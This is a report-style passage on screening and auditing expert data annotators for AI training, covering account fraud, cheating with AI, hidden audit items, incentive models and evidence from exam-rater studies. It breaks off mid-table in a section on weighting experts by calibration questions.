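When an account is bought or rented, someone other than the test-taker does the work, even if the test-taker was honest and competent. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch investigated this market by posing as buyers and account owners. One seller asked for $70 for access to an Outlier account, then another $30 and another $50, and never delivered. A man with a Kenyan phone number said he set up ten accounts a day with other people's identities. Account owners in richer countries also rent out their logins and split the pay, and one worker said the owner of his Canadian account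 gave him half. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling such access, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*.

Large operations leave more traces than small ones, so an expert who lends one account to a cousin would be much harder to notice. Workers hide their location by routing their traffic through a home internet connection in the right country, which is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN. Still, one man who offered AlgorithmWatch a team for mathematics and physics accounts complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out why. Some of the people doing the work may know their subject. One worker from Nairobi described his speciality as mathematical problem-solving, but the developer has never tested him.

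Practising on the test's item types isn't dishonest, and it may help, because someone who has looked for the first error in 50 solutions has practised part of the job. But she may have also learned that the intended error usually comes early, or that the more fluent solution is usually the flawed one. Her score would then drop if the developer changed the pattern. The fairest approach is to publish a few sample items for everyone and vary the position and type of flaw in the real ones.

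### New numbers and live questions

Fresh items are the simplest defence against leaks. In the cube problem, a computer can give each applicant a different number. One might get 1,001, where the answer is 9, and another 1,309 (7 × 11 × 17), where the answer is 3. If the second applicant answers 9, she may have copied from the first, although she would also get 9 if she wrongly believed that 11 or 17 allows three remainders. New numbers don't stop anyone from asking a model or sharing the method. New pairs of written solutions take much more work, since somebody has to check each one.

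A live conversation after the test guards against more ways of cheating. The interviewer picks two of the applicant's answers, asks how she reached them, and then changes part of each problem. For example, if Hanna has explained her answer for 1,001, she should be able to say why it triples when the factor 11 is replaced with 19. The interviewer can read these variations from a prepared sheet and needn't know as much as the applicant. An applicant may still read a model's replies from a second screen, so the follow-up questions should be quick and depend on what the applicant has just said.

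Suppose a 15-minute conversation exposes 80% of cheats but wrongly fails 5% of honest people. In the pool with ten cheats, two would get through, and the share of cheats among those admitted would fall from 25% to 7%. About 40 conversations would cost $2,000 if the interviewer and the applicant are each paid $100 an hour. Wrongly rejecting 5% of the 27 strong applicants would cost more, about $6,700, using the earlier figure of $5,000 for each one the developer has to replace.

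If each cheat costs $2,000, as much as a weak expert, catching eight of them saves $16,000, so the conversations are worthwhile. With two cheats per 100 applicants, the conversations would save about $3,200 and cost about $9,000. A developer that thinks cheating is rare should therefore interview only people whose responses look odd, and have a second interviewer speak to anyone who fails the interview.

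### Supervision, monitoring and identity checks

In a supervised sitting, an invigilator checks the applicant's identity and watches her take the test without a phone. This is the strongest protection against the use of models and hired test-takers, but specialists in a small field may live on different continents, and few will travel for a job they might not get. A developer could hold sittings at conferences the experts already attend. Supervision by webcam is cheaper, but the camera shows only part of the room.

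Screen-recording software has the same gap, because it doesn't capture a phone beside the keyboard. It also intrudes more on people's privacy, particularly if it stays on after the test. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries against Scale AI, which runs Outlier. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* calls the tracking a clear violation of the workers' right to data protection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers allegedly follow people as they work, and some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. It also reports that a research collective found the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale replied that it discloses its practices and that they require contributors'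 consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

The complaints are also about workers having to submit identity documents and a video of their face, and about the platform repeating these checks without explanation. But a single check at sign-up doesn't stop people from renting out accounts, since the owner can pass it and then hand over the login. Repeated checks make renting harder, though an owner who gets half the pay has good reason to stay available for them. A developer can at least tell workers in advance how many checks there will be and why, and switch off screen recording when the test ends.

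### Items that current models get wrong

Candidates can't cheat by asking a model if no available model can answer the item. Hume's first attempt at such a test used a difficult optimisation problem from his own work. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it, probably because many engineers had struggled with the same problem and written about it. He then turned to puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions, which the model failed and colleagues could still do better on. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well. But Hume regretted that the puzzles no longer resembled the job, and he didn't know how long they would remain effective.

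A developer hiring expert annotators may be in a better position, because it needs them most where models judge badly. Test items that models get wrong can therefore resemble the real work. One promising kind of item is a solution with a correct final answer but an invalid argument, which some model judges rarely catch. The developer should test each item on the strongest available models and retest it whenever a new one comes out.

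However, choosing items this way also selects items with wrong answer keys. If 5% of 1,000 pairs have reversed keys and a model judges 95% of pairs correctly, it will misjudge about 48 of the 950 pairs with sound keys. It will also appear to misjudge about 48 of the 50 pairs with reversed keys, because its correct answers won't match those keys. Half of the items the model seems to fail therefore have reversed keys. On these items, the best honest applicants would be marked wrong along with cheats who used the model, so experts need to check every item the model seems to fail before it enters the test.

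### False accusations and unpaid hours

One of the internal documents that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects from using software that claims to detect AI text, because the tools "are not reliable". The reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and the document tells them to judge the overall pattern. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent ChatGPT users can accurately recognise AI-written articles. However, these users were mostly editors, writers and proofreaders judging whole articles, and a one-sentence explanation on a screening test gives a reader much less evidence.

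The same document says, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because they could then hide their AI use better. This makes sense for catching people, but it leaves an honest person who writes quickly and uses a lot of dashes unable to defend herself. The ICML organisers had far stronger evidence, because two random phrases almost never appear by accident, and a person checked every case. A developer could hide a similar instruction in the text of a judging item and ask for a written explanation. This check would miss anyone who photographs the screen, and blind applicants should be exempt because their screen readers may read the instruction aloud.

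Some common precautions barely inconvenience honest people but probably don't prevent much cheating. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of the researchers who took precautions warned workers against using AI, and a third disabled copy and paste. A warning can give people the idea of using AI, and they can still type in its answers when pasting is disabled.

Each added check also takes time, often without pay. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and loss of access to work among the problems of American data workers. Passing doesn't guarantee much work either. Katya, the writer Mercor recruited, had her first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. An expert with other offers may not sit through a two-hour test, an interview and three identity checks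 on those terms. Paying for this time keeps such experts in the pool, and a developer can limit the cost by running the expensive checks only on people who pass the test.

### Testing experts with AI

A developer could avoid most of this policing by letting applicants use AI. Hume's test allowed it from the start because engineers would use it in the job, and he rejected a ban partly because it would be hard to enforce. Some preference annotators also use AI in their work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators could use AI tools under strict guidelines. On pairs with an objective answer, a model first judged whether each response was correct, and the annotator generally still read the response. A test without AI would leave out part of the skill needed for this kind of job.

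The objection to letting experts use a model is that their labels may repeat the model's judgments. Suppose two experts are each right on 90% of pairs and make unrelated mistakes. They agree 82% of the time. If both start following a model that is right on 80%, they agree every time, so their labels look more reliable but are less accurate. The developer has also paid expert rates for labels it could have got from the model for very little, and a reward model trained on them will learn the same mistakes.

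People differ in how readily they go along with a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI's labels on tables of emissions, a task with objectively right answers. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors, but more than half of the annotators hadn't answered the questions about their attitudes. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens didn't affect how people treated the next seven, so showing applicants a few of the model's failures at the start may not make them more careful.

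The developer can use the test to measure how often applicants follow a model's mistakes. Applicants see 40 pairs, each with a model's verdict, and ten of the verdicts are wrong. The developer scores those ten pairs separately. Someone who always follows the model scores 75% overall but zero on the ten. The developer can also give some applicants the same pairs without verdicts, much as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared annotators who saw a model's suggested labels with a control group who saw none. If the group with verdicts does worse on the ten, the wrong verdicts are misleading applicants.

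A middle course would be to adapt the more permissive of ICML's two rules for reviewers, which let them use a model to understand a paper but not to ask about its strengths and weaknesses. Expert annotators could similarly use a model to look up a theorem but not to ask which answer is better. The rule is clear but almost impossible to enforce when annotators work at home, because they can type both questions into the same chat window. A developer that wants judgments independent of any model would be safer banning AI from both the test and the work, and holding at least part of the test live.

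## Auditing experts with hidden checkable items

Even a live test only measures an expert on the day she takes it. Hanna may read every line of her first 50 comparisons and skim by the 300th. Her standards can also drift. After weeks of reading model-written proofs that leave out routine steps, she may stop noticing when a missing step isn't routine. Or she may rent her account to someone else who does the work for her. Hidden audit items can expose all three problems, though an expert who secretly uses a good AI model may do well on them too.

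In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers who had already qualified for this kind of task to draw boxes around faces in photographs. The workers' accuracy declined as they completed more images, both when the researchers never checked them and when they checked them only at the start. It held steady when the checks continued. Drawing boxes is duller than reading proofs, so experts may tire more slowly, but an early test probably has just as little influence on their later work.

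### Scoring a moving window

Suppose one in ten of Hanna's comparisons is a hidden audit item, and the developer scores her on the latest 20 audit items. Each new result replaces the oldest, so the score covers roughly her last 200 comparisons. A running total since her first day would change much more slowly, because 100 good early results could hide a recent slump for months.

The developer might warn her if she gets 15 or fewer of the 20 right. Another option is a window of 40 items with a warning at 32 or fewer. The table gives the chance of a warning in one full window for a strong expert, for the skimming expert of an earlier example (who was right 77% of the time), and for someone who guesses:

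| Accuracy on audit items | Window of 20 | Window of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (strong and careful) | 4% | 4% |
| 77% (skimming) | 50% | 73% |
| 50% (guessing) | 99% | over 99.9% |

The longer window catches more skimmers at the same false-alarm rate, but once an expert starts skimming, it takes twice as long to fill with new results.

False alarms add up over a long project. In 2,000 comparisons there are ten separate windows of 20 audit items, and a strong expert whose work never changes has a 36% chance of at least one warning. The chance is higher if the developer recalculates the score after every item. The developer should therefore investigate a warning rather than dismiss the expert, for example by rechecking the answer keys of the missed items and giving the expert more audit items than usual. In their final design, Hettiachchi and colleagues immediately followed each failed check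 with another, and blocked only workers who failed three in a row and had a low average.

Retraining makes sense when an expert's misses have a common cause, such as accepting any proof step labeled "standard". Removal makes sense if the expert keeps missing items after retraining. If the accuracy of an expert with a good record drops sharply within a few days, the developer should first find out who is using the account, for example by repeating the short live conversation from the entry test.

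The PRM800K project audited its labelers round by round instead of over a moving window, hiding 10 to 20 audit problems in each of the ten rounds of its main phase. The researchers left the audit labels out of the training data. A single round is weak evidence of one person's accuracy, though. If a labeler with a true accuracy of 75% saw 15 audit problems, the score would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Pooling three rounds would reduce that to about 6 points.

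### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb sets the number of audit items at the square root of the number of labels each person provides, so 20 for 400 labels. It comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, in which Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied people estimating quantities such as prices and the point differences in football games. In their simplest model, each person's estimates are too high or too low by a constant amount, plus random error. They use the audit items to measure this amount, subtract it from the person's other estimates, and average the results across people.

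If each person answers L items, of which k are audit items, the expected squared error of the final averages is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (L − k)

More audit items shrink the fraction's numerator by measuring each person's bias better, but they also shrink its denominator by leaving fewer answers to the questions that matter. The best number of audit items, k, is close to √L. For L = 400 items the exact optimum is 19, but the exact choice makes little difference. The error is only 2% or 3% above the minimum with 10 or 40 audit items, compared with 10% with 5 and 22% with 100.

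The best number of checkable items depends on the assumptions. If people differ in precision as well as bias, it is roughly √(3L), or about 35 for L = 400 labels. If the developer also scores people by how well they agree with each other on ordinary items, it falls to about L divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items in the whole project, which gives only 4 when there are 10,000. But scoring people by agreement can go badly wrong if the statistical model fits poorly, and it needs several people to label each item, which few developers can afford with experts.

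The rule gives the number of audit items that makes the combined estimates most accurate, but a developer auditing experts wants to know whether a particular person has stopped reading. Twenty items catch a skimmer only half the time, so 40 in 400 is more sensible. If a comparison takes 15 minutes and the expert earns $100 an hour, the 40 items cost $1,000 of a $10,000 wage bill.

### An annotator who works just hard enough

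These calculations treat an expert's accuracy as fixed, but she may adjust it once she knows how the developer checks her. Liu and colleagues (2025), who call audit items "golden questions", analyse this as a game. The company first offers a contract with base pay and a bonus that the annotator receives if her results on n audit items pass a test. She then chooses how much effort to put in. She dislikes effort, and dislikes each extra unit more than the last. The company sees only the n results and estimates her effort as the level that makes those results most likely.

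If an annotator's effort were fixed at a level above the pass line, her chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the company added audit items. But a strategic annotator who is almost certain to pass can work a little less at hardly any risk, so she cuts back until the effort she saves is no longer worth the extra risk of losing the bonus.

In the simplest version of the model, each audit result is a number that varies around her effort level θ with a standard deviation of 1, and she passes if the average is at least τ. A small increase in effort then raises her expected bonus at the rate

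B × √(n / 2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)² / 2)

where B is the bonus. She settles where this equals the cost of the extra effort. Solving for θ puts her above the pass line by a distance of about √(log n / n), leaving out a constant that depends on the bonus and the cost of effort. The table shows what this implies when that constant is zero. The last column assumes that her effort stays where it was with 25 items.

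| Audit items | Distance above the pass line | Chance of failing | Chance of failing with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | almost zero |

The variance of the pass-or-fail outcome is nearly equal to the chance of failing when that chance is small. With a strategic annotator, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of audit items, so four times as many items reduce it by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. The remaining variance costs the company money because the model assumes that people dislike risky pay and want compensation for it.

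The pass line therefore has to be close to the effort the developer wants, and closer still when there are many audit items. If a developer wants 90% accuracy but pays the bonus at 75%, its best experts may drift down towards 75%, and adding audit items will make it safer for them to do that.

The company could instead pay in proportion to the average audit score, for example $2 for each correct item. Its shortfall compared with a company that can see effort directly then shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/n, because her whole bonus no longer depends on a single item. But according to Liu and colleagues, the company has less control over how much effort she makes.

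Real experts may not calculate like this, and many would be embarrassed to do poor work whatever the bonus. The model is still a useful warning for projects in which experts tell each other how much of their work is checked.

### Choosing items with clear answers that look ordinary

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for audit items. The answer should be close to certain, because when careful readers split evenly on a pair, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. The item should also have the same format as the ordinary work, or the annotator can tell which items affect her pay and save her effort for those.

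They suggest finding such items with a reward model. For each pair of answers, the model gives a probability p that people will prefer the first one, and its certainty is 2 × |p − ½|. In the scoring formula for reward models, a difference of 1 between two answers' scores gives a certainty of 0.46, and a difference of 5 gives 0.99. The developer takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and human experts remove any unsuitable ones. Liu and colleagues tried this on six sets of preference data. On most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty.

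This method suits everyday questions better than expert ones. A developer hires experts because its reward model is unreliable on their subject, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Even if the model agrees with human labels 90% of the time, one answer key in ten could contradict the human label. The pairs that are easiest for a model are also likely to be easy for an expert, so they may show that she is paying attention but not that she would catch a subtle gap. In mathematics and programming, the developer can do better by using pairs of solutions that a machine has already checked for correctness.

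Liu and colleagues also tested their items on 90 Prolific workers, who chose the safer of two answers to each of nine questions. Two of the nine were audit items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 workers, these were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction telling them which answer to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven questions:

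| Type of audit item | Workers who got both right | Workers who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of item distinguished better workers from worse ones. The ordinary-looking items did so by 4 points more, but the evidence for that difference is weak. If 30 workers in each half got both items right and 15 didn't, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance.

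The experiment has other limits for a developer that hires experts. The workers were not specialists, and safety is often easier to judge than a proof. The other seven questions had fairly clear answers, so good results on them don't show good judgment on questions where the answer is less clear. The researchers told everyone in advance that there would be a check. Since every worker faced audit items, the experiment can't show whether such items make people work harder or only identify people who already work hard.

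### How annotators recognise audit items

Audit items are expensive to make, so developers tend to reuse them, which makes them easier to identify. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed that workers who pool information about the questions they have seen can pick out the likely audit items without knowing the answers, because these items come up more often than the rest. Varying small details of an item doesn't help much, since workers can also match similar items.

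The researchers simulated this using records from two real jobs in which workers classified political texts. In the larger job, 230 workers made about 76,000 judgments, and 4.3% of the questions were audit items. After a start-up period, workers who answered only the suspected audit items would have saved about half their time. Their measured accuracy would have fallen by about 4% but stayed above the 70% needed to keep working. In some versions of the other job, they would have needed only a fifth of the usual time. The simulations assumed that every worker took part, and if only a tenth did, they would save almost no time.

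An expert project has fewer people, but they may know each other. If 50 experts each see 20 of 40 audit items, each item appears 25 times on average, while an ordinary comparison may go to two or three people. If two colleagues discuss an odd proof and find they both remember it, it is probably an audit item.

Most of the defences that Checco and colleagues considered are weak or expensive. Choosing the least-used audit item each time made no significant difference. Raising the share of audit items from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the labelling cost in their example. Flagging people who answer too quickly also catches honest people who work fast. A more promising defence is to keep the same workers for longer, because each newcomer needs initial checks that use up audit items.

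A developer with machine-checkable problems has an advantage because it can keep making new items by changing the numbers. If it retires each item after five uses, the 50 experts need 200 items instead of 40. This is more work, but the stock stays too large to be worth memorising.

Style is harder to disguise. If Hanna usually compares explanations for students, even a pair of solutions to a counting problem will stand out. A better audit item for her is an open-ended request with a definite error in one of the answers. The pair about continuous functions is a good example, because it looks like any other comparison but answer B relies on a false claim. The developer needs most of its audit items to be like this, although they take longer to write than problems with a stored answer.

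### Telling annotators which items are checks

Some researchers have shown people the checks instead of hiding them. In the face-labelling experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues used "visible gold", which showed workers the correct boxes next to their own as soon as they finished an audit image. They measured accuracy by how closely the boxes overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. Workers without this feedback averaged 73.7, and those who received it on about one image in five averaged 75.5. None of the other remedies did better than no remedy, including paying more for images with more faces (69.1) and paying a bonus afterwards for each face (59.5).

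The best version scored 79.3. It checked people often at first and less often later, showed their running accuracy, and combined bonuses with the threat of being blocked. The basic schedule behind it used 11 audit images in the first 100, compared with 20 for regular checks. Warnings and bonuses on their own worked about equally well.

Part of the improvement may have come from careless workers leaving, since many workers left after a few images when they met visible checks. A crowdsourcing project can replace them, but a developer with six experts in a field can't, so it should present the checks more as feedback than as a threat.

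Checco and colleagues marked the audit items before workers answered them. They asked 244 workers to classify customer reviews of shoes and clothes. Average accuracy was 87.3% when a coloured box reliably marked every audit item and 79.4% when no items were marked. Workers spent more time on the marked items, but their accuracy on the unmarked ones didn't fall. When the markings were unreliable, the results were no different from those with no markings.

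Their simulation assumed the opposite, that workers who could spot audit items would neglect everything else. The researchers suggest that people worked better because they felt less anxious about hidden monitoring. But the jobs were short, and the workers knew the employer had supplied the markings. Experts who have learned to spot audit items on their own, over months of work, may be less conscientious.

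A developer can use both open and hidden items because they serve different purposes. Experts can learn from open items what the developer wants, and they can object when the answer key is wrong, which matters when they know more than the person who wrote it. But open items can't show how experts work when they think nobody is checking. A developer should never return an item to the hidden stock after using it openly.

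### What experts neglect when only correctness counts

So far this report has treated effort as a single quantity, but an expert comparing two answers has to divide her attention among checking whether each answer is correct, whether it addresses the question, and whether the person who asked could follow it. Machine-marked audit items mostly measure whether she noticed an error.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why this can be harmful. Suppose a worker has two tasks that draw on the same limited attention, and the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task makes time spent on it more valuable to her, so she takes time from the other task, and the larger the bonus, the more she takes. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage may work better, even when the employer has a good objective measure and the worker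 responds strongly to bonuses. On a fixed wage she gains nothing by favouring either task, and if she doesn't mind the work, she will do a reasonable amount of both.

In the repaired version of Hanna's comparison, both proofs are correct, and the choice depends on which one would help a first-year student more. Suppose she has 15 minutes for each comparison, and 30% of her pairs contain an error while 70% have two correct answers. With invented but plausible numbers, a bonus for audit results might change her work like this:

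| Time on correctness | Time on everything else | Right when one answer has an error | Right when both are correct | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 90% | 80% | 83% |
| 14 minutes | 1 minute | 94% | 60% | 70% |

Her audit score rises by 4 points while the quality of her labels falls by 13. With these numbers, the change would improve her labels only if more than 83% of the pairs contained an error.

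Her mistakes on the correct pairs may not be random, either. A six-line proof is quicker to verify than a page with a picture, so an expert in a hurry may come to prefer short answers simply because she can be sure of them. A reward model trained on her labels would then learn to favour terse proofs, even for students who can't follow them.

The damage depends on how much money is at stake. A developer can limit it by paying a flat rate and using audit results only as a minimum standard, so that an expert well above the minimum gains nothing from more checking. The annotator in Liu and colleagues' model would respond by checking less and moving closer to the minimum. For expert comparisons this is often the smaller risk, provided the minimum is high enough, because she can spend the time she saves on the rest of the judgment.

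The developer can also audit some requirements other than correctness, such as a request for a program that uses only Python's standard library. If both programs work but one imports a package outside it, the expert should prefer the other, and a computer can confirm which program follows the request. Including a few such pairs among the audit items gives the expert a reason to read the question as carefully as the answers.

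Clarity has no answer key, so another expert has to judge it. This reviewer could read 20 of Hanna's 400 comparisons in which both answers were correct, along with Hanna's one-sentence explanation of each choice. At 15 minutes each, this would cost about $500. The two experts will sometimes disagree for good reasons, so the reviewer should focus more on whether Hanna's reasons mention the student at all than on which answer she chose.

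## What known-answer tests have predicted in exam marking and expert panels

Screening tests and audits are worth running only if the experts who do well on them also give better labels on comparisons that no machine can mark. Statisticians call the strength of this link predictive validity. They usually report it as a correlation, which is 0 if test scores and the quality of later work are unrelated and 1 if the two rise together along a straight line.

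A direct study would give a machine-marked test to a group of experts, hire all of them whatever they scored, and compare their open-ended labels with careful independent judgment. Developers have little reason to hire people who fail, so their projects seldom show how the rejected applicants would have done. Two results described earlier concern preference labels, but neither settles the question. The InstructGPT team hired an unscreened group but compared only how often its members agreed with one another. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Prolific workers who passed the checks did better on the other comparisons, but the checks were the same kind of question.

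Exam organisations and risk analysts have worked on the problem for much longer. In exam marking, the test is usually a small sample of the work. Some risk analysts instead test experts on questions with known answers, then rely on those experts for questions that nobody can yet answer. This is closer to a developer's situation.

### Essay raters and the length of the test

In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored 75 responses as a test and then another 100 as the main task. All the responses came from a retired writing question in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and other people had already decided the correct scores. Raters who were more accurate on the test were also more accurate on the main task. The correlation was stronger for longer tests, but it was reasonable even for a test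 of ten responses.

Luck alone would produce that pattern. Suppose raters match the correct score 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between raters, and each rater is exactly as good at work as on the test. The correlation between test scores and scores on 100 working responses would still fall well short of 1:

| Responses in the test | Highest correlation to expect |
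|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 0.78 |

These raters are invented, not Ricker-Pedley's, but they show why a strong link can produce only a modest correlation when the test is short. Such tests are usually short. Attali (2019), in *Rater Certification Tests*, argues from how organisations use these tests that their reliability should be fairly low, and reports supporting data.

The ten-response test gave the same pass or fail result as the 75-response test for 87% of raters, which means a different result for about six of the 45. This comparison doesn't show how often either test correctly predicted the quality of a rater's later work.

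Ricker-Pedley also tried failing anyone who gave a score far from the correct one. This rule correlated better with later accuracy, but it made the short tests much worse at classifying raters, probably because such large errors are rare. A rater who makes one on 3% of responses has a 74% chance of making none in ten responses, but only a 10% chance of making none in 75. A developer could therefore record an applicant's worst mistakes, such as preferring a proof that contradicts itself, but shouldn't treat their absence from a ten-item test as strong evidence of accuracy.

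Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, studied how long a qualifying test helps raters stay accurate. Their 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of a test on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that testing raters less often than daily was unlikely to reduce their accuracy. The mix of good and bad essays may have differed from what raters normally see, and the result may depend on the type of question. The researchers didn't examine whether the people who score highest on the test are the best raters. The result suggests that developers don't need to retest experts every day, but three days is too short to support conclusions about a project lasting months.

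### What predicted accuracy among 1,329 working raters

Both GRE studies were experiments, and people may be more careful when researchers are watching. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) instead used records from a real scoring programme. In spring 2017, about 1.7 million American school pupils took an English test that included short written answers, which trained raters scored from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to give the correct score to at least 70% of the responses in one of two sets of ten. A rater who scored a 0 as a 2, or a 2 as a 0, failed that set.

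During the work, 5% of the responses were hidden audit items that experts had already scored. These gave Palermo 644,670 scores to analyse. For each one, he took the distance between the rater's score and the experts', which averaged about 0.16 points. He then estimated how much of the variation in this distance came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The response being scored | 22.1% |
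| The rater | 2.9% |
| The question | 2.9% |
| The rater's team | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 71.4% |

The choice of rater matters even though the share is only 2.9%, because that figure describes single scores, which are mostly noise. Palermo's estimates imply that raters differed with a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A rater one standard deviation worse than average was therefore off by about 0.22 points per response instead of 0.16, or roughly 40% more error.

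The same thing happens with right-or-wrong labels. If half of a developer's annotators are right 90% of the time and the other half 80%, the second half make twice as many mistakes. Yet which half a person belongs to explains only 2% of the variance in whether a single label is right. So a figure like Palermo's in a developer's own data doesn't mean that screening is pointless.

Qualifying scores predicted accuracy at work, but only slightly. Each extra percentage point of agreement on the test went with at most about 0.001 points less error per response, so two raters 20 percentage points apart on the test would differ by no more than about 0.02 points per response at work. Raters who had confused a 0 with a 2 while qualifying were also worse by 0.02 points than raters with similar overall agreement on the test, a gap of about a third of the standard deviation between raters.

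These effects probably understate how well the test predicts performance, because everybody in the data had passed it. The people who failed might have performed much worse, and their absence narrows the range of scores. The qualifying scores were also based on only 10 or 20 responses per set of similar questions, so luck affected them a lot.

Experience made no difference, whether a rater had worked on fewer than four scoring projects or more than eight. Neither did having a higher degree or being a current teacher. This result fits the earlier findings about exam markers, since every rater had at least a four-year degree. Like those findings, it is an equally weak guide to judging research proofs.

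Expert annotators mostly work from home, so two results about working conditions are relevant to them. Remote raters were about as accurate as those in scoring centres. Evening raters were worse by 0.012 points, over half the effect of a bad miss on the qualifying test, although their shifts were shorter. They may have been tired after another job, or they may have differed from daytime raters in other ways.

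The average accuracy of Palermo's raters didn't change over the weeks of scoring, although individual raters varied considerably from day to day. The hidden checks they faced throughout may explain why their average stayed the same, unlike that of the workers who drew boxes around faces without continued checks.

The response accounted for almost eight times as much variation as the rater. Some responses were hard for nearly everybody to score. If this is also true of expert comparisons, paying a second expert to read the hardest pairs may improve the labels more than raising the pass mark.

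Exam raters and expert annotators both read free text and make judgments that no machine can fully check. But the raters worked from written scoring rules with example answers for every score, and their test was the same task as the job. The same kind of senior judge also set the correct scores in both, so part of the link between test scores and job performance could come from raters learning how those judges think. A developer who tests mathematicians on pairs of solutions where one is provably wrong, and then asks them which of two correct explanations is clearer, should expect a weaker link.

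### Crowd workers who agreed with one another

Rating summaries is closer to comparing model answers, because the text is often machine-written and may have no settled scoring key. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and tried to find the few who could rate summaries well.

The workers first studied examples and then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the original article. The researchers marked these answers against their own. A visible but easy-to-overlook instruction told workers to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 people missed it. Of the 200 workers, 26 passed with at most one mistake. Those 26 then had to rate 40 more summaries for how well each captured the most important information, which took about an hour. This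 stage tested only whether they would finish, and 12 did.

All 12 screened workers accepted the real task, which was to score how much information a summary shared with a reference summary, and eight completed it within a week. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle any number of raters. Alpha was 0.534 for the screened workers and 0.080 for 276 unscreened ones.

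Much of that gap may come from excluding people who weren't reading. In the first test, leaving out those who missed the hidden instruction alone raised average agreement from 0.25 to 0.41. A pool of doctorate holders presumably contains fewer such people, so screening would help less there. Finer differences in test scores may also have mattered. On the 40 summaries, the four workers with perfect tests agreed with one another more (0.443) than the eight who had made a mistake (0.358), but with so few people this could be chance, and one of the eight had submitted ratings faster than most people could read the articles.

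The researchers then compared the workers' scores with expert judgments on 50 of the questions and found a correlation of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantial, or even negative. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. Scores from workers recruited through CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted annotators, correlated with the screened workers' scores but hardly at all with the experts'. Perhaps both groups of workers understood the task in the same way and the experts understood it differently.

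A developer that measures its experts only by how often they agree could make the same mistake. If every mathematician on a project read "better" as "more rigorous" when the developer meant "more useful to a student", they would agree very closely on labels that were wrong for the purpose. The study doesn't show whether the screening itself failed, because the expert standard was also unreliable. Agreement among the study's experts on these questions was only 0.52, about the same as among the workers.

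As in expert comparisons, the answers in this case could not be determined mechanically, and the test differed somewhat from the work, since the workers qualified on one kind of rating and were then paid to do another. But both tasks consisted of judging summaries, and neither required the specialist knowledge that developers hire experts for.

### Weighting experts by questions with known values

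Engineers often need numbers that nobody can measure in time, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt or how far a radioactive plume will spread. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method for such cases called the classical model. Experts answer calibration questions, whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn, and target questions, which have no available answer. The analysts score each expert on the calibration questions, then weight the experts by their scores when combining their answers to the target questions.

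*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a calibration question from a study of food-borne illness. Experts estimate how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. Each expert gives a median estimate, a lower bound with a 5% chance that the true value is below it, and an upper bound with a 5% chance that the true value is above it. The true value was 200.

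Suppose three experts estimate how many of 1,000 samples tested positive at each of ten laboratories. They know nothing that distinguishes the laboratories, so each expert gives the same three figures for every laboratory. The true values are 130, 180, 230, 260, 290, 310, 340, 400, 520 and 640.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% figures | True values in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product |
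|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100, 300, 700 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.162 |
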